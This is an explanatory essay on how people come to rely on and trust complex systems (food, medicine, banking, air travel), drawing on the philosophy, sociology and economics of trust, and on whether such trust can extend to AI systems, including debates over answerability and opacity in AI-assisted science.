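# Trust in complex sociotechnical systems and what it implies for trust in AI

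## What it means to rely on, and to trust, people, institutions and machines

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that produce a result together. Examples include air travel, online banking, and the supply of medicines and supermarket food. Hardly anyone who uses these systems could run or inspect them. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have studied for decades how people come to depend on them anyway, and when they are right to do so. Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in many of these systems, and the older research bears on a newer dispute about whether, and on what grounds, anyone should trust AI.

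Someone who eats breakfast at home, collects a prescription, pays for a coffee by card at the airport and boards a plane depends on many things she cannot check. The milk on her cereal came from a farm by way of a tanker, a dairy and a refrigerated lorry. She can read the date on the carton and smell the milk, but she cannot count the bacteria in it or find out whether the dairy heated it for long enough. At the pharmacy she can compare the name on the label with her own, but she has to leave it to a manufacturer, a regulator and the researchers who ran the trials to establish whether each tablet contains the stated dose and whether the drug works. Her card payment passes through two banks, a card network and a good deal of software, and she sees only an amount on a screen and, later, a line on a statement. On the plane she can check little beyond her own seat belt.

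In *AI and Trust*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier listed what and whom he had trusted before half past ten one morning. The list included his phone's alarm, a taxi driver, thousands of other drivers, the pilot, and everyone in the food supply chain who could have poisoned his breakfast. He had also used a cash machine, and admitted that he could not describe the banking system behind it.

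### Reliance and trust

To rely on a person, an institution or a thing is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whatever makes it perform. Trust is reliance plus something more, and philosophers disagree about what that is. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, calls it the "extra factor". The usual candidates are goodwill, commitment and responsibility.

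In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that to trust a person is to depend on their good will towards oneself, not just on their habits, fear of punishment or interest in profit. She imagined a food shop after someone has poisoned goods on the shelves. Customers may have nowhere else to go, or they may keep buying because they count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, or on the shopkeeper's wish to make money. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she wrote. Reliance and trust often occur together, as when customers count on the shopkeeper's greed and also believe that he would rather not hurt them.

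Baier distinguished trust from reliance by what happens when each fails. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, or at least let down, while someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied on his routine and not on his good will. People get angry at printers too, so the test has to be whether feeling betrayed would be fitting, regardless of who feels it.

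Suppose the traveller's friend has promised to feed her cat while she is away, but goes to a party instead. She has a grievance, and can reasonably want an explanation and an apology. Now suppose that the airport lift stops between floors. She may be late, annoyed and frightened, but it would make no sense to demand an apology from the lift. If she then learns that an inspector signed the safety certificate without opening the machine room, she can reasonably feel betrayed by the inspector.

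A hospital is harder to classify than a friend or a lift. If a tired nurse misreads a chart and gives a patient the wrong dose, the hospital has failed the patient. If its managers knew that the infusion pumps were faulty and kept quiet, most people would say that the hospital had betrayed the patient, even if nobody there wished her harm or knew her name. It is less clear whether the hospital itself betrayed her or only the managers did. Durán and Pozzi think that the step from trusting individuals to trusting institutions should not be very difficult, and they give the World Health Organization as an example of a body that can be trustworthy because of its priorities. Schneier is more sceptical. He has confidence in the reliability and predictability of an airline or a bank, but he thinks that people who treat a corporation as a friend make a category error. Most of the systems in the traveller's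 morning are more like the hospital than like the friend or the lift, which is one reason why the argument about AI is hard to settle by defining terms.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, arranges accounts of trust on a scale from thick to thin. Thick accounts, such as Baier's, include goodwill or moral responsibility, so they apply only to agents who can answer for their choices. Thin accounts require less. The philosopher Philip Nickel, for instance, holds that to trust something is to believe that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it, which leaves room for trusting a machine. Two people could agree on every fact about the lift and still differ over whether anyone trusts it. The choice of account matters because on a thick account a failure gives the injured person a claim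 against someone, while on a thin one it may only give her a reason to stop using the lift.

Baier added that trust is usually a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and B has some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple, thinking it would look better, has acted in an untrustworthy way however kind her intentions, because she took on more than the parents had entrusted to her. So even on Baier's account, which makes goodwill central to trust, the trusted party needs both goodwill and an understanding of where the job ends.

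Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make trust in the other party well placed. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, because they did not know she was unqualified. People can also distrust someone who is trustworthy, as when prejudice about sex or race leads them to disbelieve a reliable witness. A survey that finds high or low public trust in AI therefore does not establish whether the AI is trustworthy.

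### Believing things on other people's evidence

The traveller believes that her tablets lower blood pressure, though she has never read a trial and might not understand one if she did. This is epistemic dependence, which means believing something because of evidence or skill that other people have and the believer lacks. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) describes it as person B having good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a proposition, p. B's reasons are that A has done the necessary work and knows what she is talking about. They are not evidence for p, because hearing that A has evidence does not strengthen the case for p. Any chain of such appeals therefore has to end with somebody who holds the evidence itself.

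Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something on an expert's word even if they have not done the research, could perhaps never learn to do it, cannot judge its quality and may not even understand it. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. Someone who tried to check everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. Getting a second opinion does not remove this dependence, because a person who asks one doctor about another is still relying on a doctor's word.

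The same thing happens among experts. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported measurements on 47 events involving "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five geographic groups for the analysis, and one group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. They were all experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and neither they nor the theorists could have designed and built the apparatus.

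Each of the 99 has good evidence for some piece of the result and, for the rest, good reasons to believe that a colleague has the evidence. If knowledge required holding all the evidence oneself, nobody would know the result, and much of modern science would not count as knowledge. Hardwig found that unacceptable and offered two ways out. A member might know "vicariously", through knowing that the others know, or perhaps only the team knows, so that its members may say "we know" but not "I know". He left the choice to the reader. Either way, knowing the result requires that the colleagues were competent and honest, which is why, as he noted, the discovery of a fraud horrifies scientists so much.

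He conceded that a layperson can be taken in by a false expert, as Alemi's patients were, and may have no rational way to choose when experts disagree. But he also pointed out that an outsider can sometimes judge the people behind a claim. The traveller cannot assess a pharmacologist's statistics, but she may be able to find out who paid for the study, whether its author has lied before, or whether the profession tends to cover for its own. These questions matter more to her than to the author's peers, who can test the argument directly. Koskinen describes how scientists, too, limit their dependence through peer review, training and records that let others check the work later. These arrangements reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, because someone still has to trust the reviewers.

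### Confidence, assurance and the person at the counter

Baier and Hardwig both began from one person depending on others. Sociologists and social psychologists have looked more at the situation in which people depend on others, and several use "trust" more narrowly than philosophers do. Niklas Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguished trust from confidence by whether people make a choice. People have confidence when they do not consider an alternative, as when they go for a Sunday walk without asking whether a car will leave the road and hit them. They trust when they could decline but go ahead despite the risk, as when they buy a used car or hire a new babysitter. When disappointed, people who had confidence blame the outside world, while those who trusted also regret their decision.

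The same relation can involve either confidence or trust. Seeing a doctor may feel like a risky choice or like the only thing to do. Anyone who takes part in an economy needs confidence in money, but choosing one investment over another takes trust. Luhmann thought that elections turn some political confidence into trust, which turns back into confidence when voters conclude that the ballot changes nothing. The flight is probably the closest of the traveller's four transactions to trust in his sense, because she could have taken a train. She did not choose the card network, and may never have heard of the dairy.

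Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994), in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, distinguish assurance from trust by the grounds for expecting cooperation. They define assurance as the perception that the other party's incentives will lead it to cooperate. This means relying on a known mechanism or incentive that leaves the other party little reason or room to act otherwise. They define trust as a favourable bias in judging a partner about whom one has incomplete information. Baier's customers who count on the security guards have assurance but not trust, and much of Schneier's reliance on his airline also looks like assurance.

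They hypothesized that long-standing commitments give people assurance that they won't be cheated but cause them to miss better offers elsewhere, and that a general readiness to trust helps people leave such commitments. They thought these networks were more important in Japan than in the United States, so they expected Americans to trust strangers more. A questionnaire with 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents supported most of their predictions. The Americans reported more trust in people in general and gave more weight to reputation, while the Japanese saw dealing through personal relations as more useful. This evidence is self-reported, three decades old and from only two countries, so the national contrast is weaker support than the distinction between trust and assurance needs. The distinction is still useful because a society can have a great deal of successful cooperation but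 little trust in this sense, if its members have arranged matters so that they seldom need it.

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, the sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990) used the term "abstract systems" for bodies of organised expertise such as medicine or aviation, and "access points" for the places where the public meets them. *Abstract Systems*, a short entry in the You On AI Encyclopedia, gives the doctor, the pilot and the banker as examples. Each represents a system that laypeople cannot see into and judge partly by the encounter. For the traveller, the access points are the pharmacist and the cabin crew. A calm voice on the intercom reassures her, although it carries almost no information about the state of the engines. Access points, of which Alemi was one, can therefore make a system seem either more or less reliable than it is.

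### When a risk on someone is worth taking

None of this yet tells the traveller how likely good performance has to be before reliance makes sense. The sociologist James Coleman treated the decision as a bet. Let p be the probability that the other party performs, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not. Someone who compares the expected gain with the expected loss should place trust when

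p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as requiring p to exceed L ÷ (G + L). Bacharach and colleagues describe a matching situation as a game. The truster ends up better off than before if the other party keeps faith and worse off if it does not, and the other party has something to gain by not keeping it.

When the gain and the loss are equal, relying on a party is worthwhile if it is more likely than not to perform. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 1,000, the probability p that it performs must satisfy 10p > 1,000 − 1,000p, so p must be above 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or about 0.9901. At 0.99 the bet is slightly bad, with an expected gain of 9.9 against an expected loss of 10. At 0.995 it is good, with an expected gain of 9.95 against an expected loss of 5. Relying on a party that performs 98 times in 100 would therefore be a mistake, even though 98 per cent sounds like an excellent record.

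Both quantities depend on what else the person could do. A patient who will die without an operation loses little by trusting a mediocre surgeon, whereas one who wants a mole removed for cosmetic reasons can be choosy. Luhmann would have objected that such arithmetic leaves trust out. He agreed that trust arises only where the possible damage may exceed the advantage sought, but held that a person who keeps the risk within acceptable limits is simply calculating. He may be right about the psychology, but the formula still shows how much a reasonable person would need to know. If the traveller values her life at a million times the convenience of flying, p has to be above 0.999999. No passenger has worked out such a figure from her own experience of aeroplanes. Her reliance can be reasonable only if something other than her own checking keeps p that high, and if she has some grounds for believing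 that it does.

### What changes with AI

Suppose the traveller's bank uses an AI model to screen card payments for fraud. Such a model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program does well on many examples. No programmer writes the rules it uses to tell fraudulent payments from legitimate ones. The company that trains the model is its developer, and the organisation that puts it to use, here the bank, is its deployer. One company can be both. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with some authority to act. An example is an assistant that detects a cancelled flight, books another and pays with the traveller's card. Like the babysitter, it has discretion and can overstep it.

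Every system the traveller met was opaque to her in a loose sense. In the stricter sense, a system is opaque when nobody can follow in detail how it reaches its results. Koskinen takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys and applies it to many AI applications now used in science, whose computations are too fast and too complex for anyone to grasp fully. A jet engine is opaque only in the loose sense, because an engineer can follow how it works even if a passenger cannot. As Koskinen reconstructs the usual view of scientific instruments, scientists may rely on a device they do not understand as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it.

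For the engine, Hardwig's chain ends with people who can explain why the engine works. For an AI model's output, it may end with people who can describe how they trained the model and how often it has been right, but not why it gave this answer. People disagree about whether that is a good enough place to stop, and about whether the model itself could ever be a party to trust. The traveller has reasons for relying on the dairy, the pharmacist, the bank and the airline, though she has never spelled out most of them. Which features of that everyday reliance carry over to AI?

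## What makes reliance on strangers reasonable

Like most people, the traveller never asked why the dairy, the pharmacist, the bank and the airline would treat her properly. *Liars and Outliers* (Schneier, 2012) tries to explain why most encounters between strangers go well. It begins with a man who came to Schneier's door and said he was there to unclog a drain. Schneier let him in without checking who he was. The man fixed the drain, accepted a cheque without question and left, and neither of them had worried that the other would rob him.

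### Morals, reputation, law and security technology

Schneier names four things that keep strangers honest: morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technology. Sarrel (2012), in *"Liars and Outliers" by Bruce Schneier*, summarises how they differ. Morals work from inside a person's head, and they are why most people don't steal even when no guard is watching. Reputation works through how other people respond. Laws and other institutional rules penalise misconduct and occasionally reward good conduct. Security technology includes locks that keep a thief out, alarms that interrupt him, audits that identify him afterwards, and measures that help the victim recover.

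All four apply to the traveller's milk. The farmer would probably be ashamed to make a child ill, the dairy would lose its supermarket contracts, both would risk prosecution under food law, and a seal on the carton shows whether anyone has opened it.

Each support has gaps that the others may fill. In *Security Systems*, a chapter of the book, Schneier gives the example of hotel towel theft. Most guests think that stealing is wrong. Many hotels also print their name on the towels so that a thief would be embarrassed when friends saw them in the bathroom, but the logo can also make a towel more tempting as a souvenir. The law forbids the theft, but nobody will prosecute a guest over one towel. A hotel that still loses too many towels has to add its own security measures.

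Schneier holds that morals and reputation work from person to person, while laws and security technology can support dealings among very large numbers of strangers. According to *Review of Liars and Outliers*, this is because people in a small community know who has cheated, but that knowledge becomes harder to pass on as a society grows. Schneier compares two ways of sending a parcel across town. A friend will take it out of friendship, and the sender knows from experience how reliable she is. A sender who uses the post office may know nobody there and relies mainly on laws and technologies, but only this kind of service can grow into a global delivery network.

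Schneier may underrate reputation here. He credits Uber's safety partly to constant surveillance and partly to star ratings, which are a way for software to show passengers the reputation of a driver they have never met. Reputation can scale in a way that word of mouth does not, if someone builds a system to record it and pass it on.

### What a cheat stands to lose

Economists explain the force of reputation with a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other again and again and each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose that a pharmacy earns a profit of 10 a period from the traveller for as long as she keeps coming back. The owner values future money less than present money, and a discount factor of 0.9 means that each period of waiting takes a tenth off its value. Next period's 10 is worth 9 today, the following period's is worth 8.1, and so on without end.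 The future business is therefore worth

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 10 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90

If the owner sells the traveller fake tablets and she finds out, she leaves and he loses the 90 in future profit. Cheating pays only if it brings in over 90 more than the honest profit for the current period. The traveller only has to believe that the owner can do this sum, not that he is a good person.

Sellers have less reason to be honest when they expect little future business. An airport stall that will never serve the customer again has no future business with her to lose, and a firm about to close has little to lose with anyone. If the pharmacy's owner comes to think his shop has only an even chance of surviving each period, his effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the future business is worth about 8 instead of 90. A fraud worth 50 then becomes attractive, though the customer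 may see no change in the shop.

Reputation also protects customers less when quality is harder to judge. A customer notices stale bread, but she may never learn that a blood-pressure tablet contained too little of the drug. If she would discover the fraud only one time in ten, the owner's expected loss falls from 90 to 9. Reputation then gives her little protection unless someone else tests the product and publishes the result.

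Laws can fill part of that gap through deterrence. In the standard economic account, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, a penalty deters a purely self-interested person when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If cheating brings in 1,000 and inspectors catch 5 per cent of cheats, the penalty must be above 1,000 ÷ 0.05, or 20,000, to deter cheating. If they caught half, anything above 2,000 would do. A government can therefore make up for fewer inspections with harsher penalties, but only up to a point, because nobody can pay more than they have. A company with assets of 5,000 faces an expected loss of at most 250 at a 5 per cent detection rate, and fines will not deter it unless inspectors catch more than one cheat in five. Fines also deter only those who mind losing money, and an AI model, unlike a dairy company, may not.

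No single support has to be sufficient, because their effects can add up. Suppose a fraud would earn the pharmacy 100. An expected fine of 50 and an expected 45 in lost business offset 95 of that, so the owner's conscience has to offset only the remaining 5. This assumes that conscience offsets a fixed amount, an assumption that a large experiment with lost wallets later called into question.

### Licences, judges and medieval fairs

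The traveller does not know the pharmacist's discount factor or the local rate of inspection, but she can see a licence on the wall. In a 1986 study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920, the sociologist Lynne Zucker distinguished trust built through past dealings, trust extended to people of similar background, and institution-based trust, which rests on formal arrangements such as licences, professional credentials and guarantees. She argued that migration and unstable businesses weakened the first two kinds in that period, and that formal arrangements developed to replace them. For example, a newcomer to a city who could not ask her family which doctor was honest could look for a diploma.

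A guarantee also changes the seller's incentives. A shop that promises to replace faulty goods loses money by selling them, so a buyer has some reason to rely on the goods even if she cannot judge them herself. A credential only passes on the result of someone else's check, so it is no more reliable than that check. Zholia Alemi's patients, for example, relied on a medical qualification that she did not have.

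Merchants faced the same difficulty long before there were licensing boards. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how reputation could restrain traders who seldom met the same partner twice. Their setting was the trade fairs of medieval Champagne, where merchants sometimes showed samples and promised to deliver the rest later. In their model, an honest deal earns each side 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner gets α, more than 1, and the partner loses β. If they trade only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

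Now suppose that merchants keep changing partners but everybody knows everybody's record, and that whoever meets a cheat next cheats him in return. No merchant then gains by departing from the rule, provided that the discount factor δ is high enough:

δ ≥ the larger of (α − 1) ÷ (1 + β) and β ÷ (1 + β)

The first fraction concerns the decision to cheat. A merchant who cheats gains an extra α − 1 today, but next period he loses β instead of earning 1, which leaves him 1 + β worse off in that period. The second fraction concerns the decision to accept punishment after cheating, which the merchant has reason to do because cheating again would only prolong it. With α at 2 and β at 1, both fractions are 0.5, so honest trade can last if merchants value next period's profit at least half as much as today's, even if the victim never meets the cheat again.

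The weak point is the assumption that everybody knows everybody's record, because keeping everyone informed is impractical in a large community. Milgrom and colleagues argued that private judges solved this problem. Before a deal, a merchant paid a judge to tell him whether his partner had an unpaid judgment against him. If the partner then cheated, the merchant could complain and the judge could award damages. The judge could not seize the goods of someone who had left town, but other merchants would learn of the unpaid award when they asked, and would refuse to deal with the cheater. Only a merchant who had asked before the deal could complain afterwards, so each had a selfish reason to make the enquiries on which they all depended.

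The model's reasoning is stronger than its account of the history. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) finds that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne had appointed fair-wardens by the 1170s, and by the 1260s these wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Courts run by the count, the towns and the church competed for the merchants' cases, which gave each court a reason to judge fairly. The counts also protected merchants well beyond their own territory. When men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants travelling through Italy to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims were compensated.

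Reputation still mattered in this arrangement, but much of it was the count's. The fairs brought him large revenues as long as foreign merchants kept coming. After a French nobleman robbed a party of moneychangers in 1148, Count Thibault II complained that such an injury threatened "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". Like the pharmacist, he had future business to protect, and he did so by enforcing the law.

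A similar dispute surrounds the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century, who employed agents overseas. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders kept these agents honest by sharing information within a coalition. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, denied that the coalition had existed and held that the traders used the formal legal system, although some belonged to a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders: Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie* is a rejoinder to their paper. Because of these disputes, the cases are poor evidence that strangers can trade without public law, but the Champagne model still explains what a reputation system needs to work.

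### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested how honest strangers are when reputation, law and security technology give them little reason to be. The study used 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel, police station or similar place, told an employee he had found it in the street, asked them to take care of it and left. The wallets were transparent card cases holding a key, a grocery list and business cards with the supposed owner's name and e-mail address. Some also held money, worth US$13.45 after adjustment for local prices. The researchers counted how many recipients e-mailed the owner within 100 days.

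People reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries and significantly lower in none. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets held a larger sum, US$94.15. The reporting rate in those three countries rose from 46 per cent with no money to 61 per cent with the smaller sum and 72 per cent with the larger.

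Few people expected the rate to rise with the amount of money. In a survey about the United States, 299 members of the public predicted rates of 73, 65 and 55 per cent for the three amounts, from smallest to largest. The 279 leading academic economists who were asked the same question came closer, with 69, 69 and 66 per cent, but they did not predict a rise either.

Fear of punishment does not seem to explain the result. Security cameras, bystanders and differences between American states' lost-property laws made no meaningful difference. People were not pocketing the cash before returning the wallet, since the wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98 per cent of the money. Leaving out the key, which was valuable only to the owner, lowered reporting by about 9 percentage points, so some recipients apparently cared about the owner's loss. In surveys, people also rated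 keeping a wallet as more like stealing when it held more money. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the temptation to cheat and the discomfort of seeing oneself as a thief both grow with the sum, and that the discomfort sometimes grows faster.

Critics have mostly objected to using e-mail to measure honesty. China had the lowest reporting rate, but ordinary people there seldom use e-mail, as Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs…*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and went back for the wallets. According to Yan (2023), in *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty*, an article in the state-run *China Daily*, recipients e-mailed the owner in 27.4 per cent of cases, but the team recovered 77.8 per cent of the wallets. Many people had kept the wallet safe without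 writing to its owner. When Hung and colleagues put a code for the messaging app WeChat on 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai, 59.3 per cent of recipients made contact, though the researchers warn against comparing that figure directly with the original reporting rate.

Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn replied to the Chinese team in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, defending e-mail as a sign of honesty. Among recovered wallets that had held money, some of it was missing from 13 per cent when the recipient had not e-mailed and from 5 per cent when the recipient had, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also noted that the Chinese data repeated their main finding that recipients were more likely to e-mail when the wallet contained money. The e-mail objection weakens the ranking of countries much more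 than it weakens this finding, because recipients of wallets with and without money had the same means of getting in touch. Ethics Unwrapped also objects that the assistant who handed in the wallet had apparently just chosen not to keep it, which may have prompted the employee to behave as well as he had.

Even on a generous reading, conscience alone does not make strangers nearly reliable enough for the traveller. If a stranger performs 51 per cent of the time, the risk is reasonable under Coleman's condition only when the possible gain is at least 96 per cent of the possible loss. She might hand in a cheap umbrella on those terms, but no one would board an aeroplane. Enforcement has limits too, since even very strong institutions cannot control every part of life and the rest depends on people's own honesty (Gachter and Schulz 2016). Gachter and Schulz suggest that strong institutions and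 honesty may reinforce each other, because people tend to do what they see most others do, and widespread corruption may make honest people less honest.

### Relying without looking

If these supports are sound, the traveller's reliance is well placed, but that alone does not make it reasonable. She could still have no good reason for it, because she has never examined the supports, for example by reading the food regulations or looking up the pharmacist's licence.

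One reply is that people may rely on strangers by default where others are checking them. Inspectors test the milk, rival firms and journalists look for scandals, and customers who fall ill complain or sue. A customer does not need to repeat these checks, just as one of Hardwig's 99 physicists does not need to repeat a colleague's measurements. Schneier sees this as a benefit of living in such a society, because people can ignore the details of dealings they find predictable.

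One objection is that the customer is free-riding, because she benefits from checks she does nothing to support. Whether this matters depends on how many others do the same. Suppose a dairy has 1,000 customers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of sending a sample to a laboratory in a given year. The chance that nobody sends one is about 1 in 23,000. If each customer becomes ten times less likely to send a sample, that chance rises to 37 per cent, and if each becomes a hundred times less likely, it rises to 90 per cent. No customer would notice the decline, and each would still be relying on the others.

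Societies deal with free-riding by not leaving the checks to volunteers. In the Champagne model, merchants who failed to make enquiries lost access to the judge. The traveller pays for food inspectors through her taxes and for the airline's maintenance checks through her fare, so it is hardly fair to call her a free-rider just because she does no checking herself. But payment does not guarantee that the checks are done or are honest, and the people who do them have their own incentives.

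The objection that the first traveller is merely lucky is harder to answer. A second traveller might be in a country where dairies can buy their safety certificates. Her milk also smells fine, and the carton has the same stamp. If both women have the same evidence, the first seems luckier but no more reasonable.

Over time, however, their evidence can diverge if bad news can get out. Suppose a customer initially thinks inspection is equally likely to work or to be corrupt, and suppose that working inspection never produces a scandal. Where newspapers and courts are free, corrupt inspection might have a 90 per cent chance of being exposed within a year. After a year without a scandal, the probability that inspection works rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91 per cent. Where officials can suppress bad news, and corruption has only a 10 per cent chance of being exposed, a year without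 a scandal raises the probability only to about 53 per cent. The first traveller can therefore learn something from years of breakfasts without incident, even if she never thinks of them as evidence. She learns much less about harms that take decades to appear, or that nobody would trace to the milk.

This justification for default reliance depends on where a person lives and how institutions have treated people like her. *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, by Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, compares the wallet results with a long-running survey that asks whether most people can be trusted or one needs to be very careful. In countries where more people chose trust, more of the wallets were reported. A different survey question, about whether people have only the best intentions, did not predict reporting rates in the same way, and national averages don't show whether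 any particular person judges well. Still, the pattern suggests that people in low-trust countries are often describing their surroundings correctly rather than simply being cynical.

Averages also hide differences within a country. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and withheld treatment from them. A Black American who later doubted a public health campaign had evidence that many of her white neighbours lacked or ignored. The existence of medical regulators would not have answered her doubt, because the government itself ran the study.

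People often rely on institutions they have good reason to distrust. Schneier gives the example of the local police, whom residents have to rely on because there is no other force in town. This reliance can be rational, since the alternative may be no protection at all, but it does not show that the police have earned the residents' trust.

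## The view that only those who can answer for their actions can be trusted

Residents who distrust their police can demand an explanation from an officer, complain to his superiors and blame him if he lied. It would make no sense to do any of this to his breathalyser. Several philosophers think that AI is like the breathalyser in this respect. They hold that trust makes sense only towards someone who can answer for what they do, and that people can rely on present AI systems but cannot trust them. They object to calling AI trustworthy, though not to using it, because they think doing so lets the people who should answer for these systems avoid blame.

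### Three accounts of trust applied to a machine

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) responds to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body whose 2019 guidelines proposed that people should trust AI technology itself, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan divides trust into five components and asks which of them can be present when someone trusts a machine. The first three are that the person is confident the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. A passenger in a self-driving car can meet all three. The other two are that the person may feel betrayed if the other party fails, and has some expectation about its motives.

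Ryan considers three accounts of trust. On the affective account, which is close to Baier's, the trusted party must act out of goodwill and be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it. Ryan argues that engineers can give a machine goals, but nothing matters to it because it feels nothing. On the normative account, the trusted party has a commitment and deserves blame for breaking it, and Ryan holds that an AI system cannot bear blame. On the rational account, trusting is just predicting good performance, and motives are irrelevant. AI satisfies this account, but Ryan argues that it describes reliance rather than trust.

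Ryan's main evidence is a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well, but only because he fears legal sanctions. On the rational account, the women can trust him because his record is good. Ryan thinks they can only rely on him, and by the same reasoning Coleman's bet would describe reliance rather than trust. The example is convincing about the employer because his good behaviour hides contempt, which might come out if the law changed. It is less convincing about machines. A navigation app has no contempt to hide, so someone who agrees with Ryan about the employer could still think that a good record is all we should require of the app.

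Ryan also discusses a story by Herman Tavani, who imagines that his wife needs to get to hospital and the robot chauffeur of their self-driving car will not drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down but concedes that he could not fairly accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software allowed nothing else. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, systems built for specific tasks, and set more general systems aside as speculative. That restriction matters more now that one language model can draft a contract and book a flight. But his reasons concern feeling and responsibility, and a system does not acquire either just by doing more kinds of work.

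### Being moved by someone's trust

*Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al's summary of his journal article, makes a related argument about the purpose of trust, building on Karen Jones's work on trustworthiness. Depending on each other makes people vulnerable, and trust reduces that vulnerability by giving those who are trusted an extra reason to do what is expected of them. A trustworthy friend keeps a secret partly because someone is counting on her to keep it. A car is no less likely to break down because its driver is counting on it, and YouTube does not recommend better videos to people who trust it. Al concludes that people merely rely on such systems.

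He allows trust in institutions, because the people in a hospital can respond to their patients' trust. If they were all indifferent to it, he says, the hospital would not be trustworthy even if it gave perfect care. This is a hard case for his view, because it is not obvious what the patients would be missing. In practice, indifferent staff are unlikely to keep giving perfect care when they are tired or when something happens that the rules do not cover, so patients have good reason to want staff who care. If the care stayed perfect whatever happened, the patients would still lack something, but the lack would not affect their health.

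Pepijn Al also thinks people can trust dogs, since a dog can respond to trust. Ryan thinks an owner whose dog tears up the couch can only be disappointed. Their disagreement shows that responding to trust and answering for one's actions are separate requirements. Nobody expects a dog to explain itself or accept moral blame, so if people can trust dogs, trust does not require answerability. People might then be able to trust a future AI system that responds to trust in the right way, long before anyone could hold it responsible.

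### Koskinen's argument about science

The most careful version of the view concerns science. Koskinen calls it the "necessary trust view" and traces it back to Hardwig. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists often depend, as Hardwig's physicists did, on colleagues whose work they cannot check.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only if they can trust those colleagues, in a sense that requires the colleagues to be capable of taking responsibility. The community must also keep that trust under control through checks such as peer review.
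3. An instrument is acceptable if someone they can trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Many of the AI tools now used in science are opaque in the strict sense, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them.
5. The tools cannot take responsibility either.
6. Scientists who use these tools therefore depend on something for which nobody can properly answer, and the best available account of collective science does not cover what they are doing.

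Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory explanation of why it is reasonable to accept the results scientists get using AI. She does not say that these results are wrong or that scientists should stop using AI. She agrees that opacity is harmless when scientists use AI only to come up with hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

Her main example of a scientific tool is the image classifier, a program that learns from labelled pictures to identify what a new picture shows. Suppose ecologists use one to count gulls in photographs of a cliff. Somebody has to decide whether to count a grey smudge that may be a gull. Counting every smudge exaggerates the population, while ignoring them all could hide its recovery. Which error is worse depends partly on what people will do with the result. A colleague who sorted the pictures by hand could say how she decided which smudges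 to count, and others could object. The team can make the classifier more or less likely to count smudges overall, but nobody can say exactly what made it accept one and reject another.

Classifiers can also fail in ways that no human observer would. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that anyone could print and place in a scene. People saw a jumble of colours, but classifiers labelled the image a toaster, almost regardless of the lighting, the camera angle and the other objects in the picture. It was not entirely clear why the patch worked. Koskinen is more worried about mistakes that look plausible than about obvious ones, such as identifying toasters on a cliff, which a team would notice.

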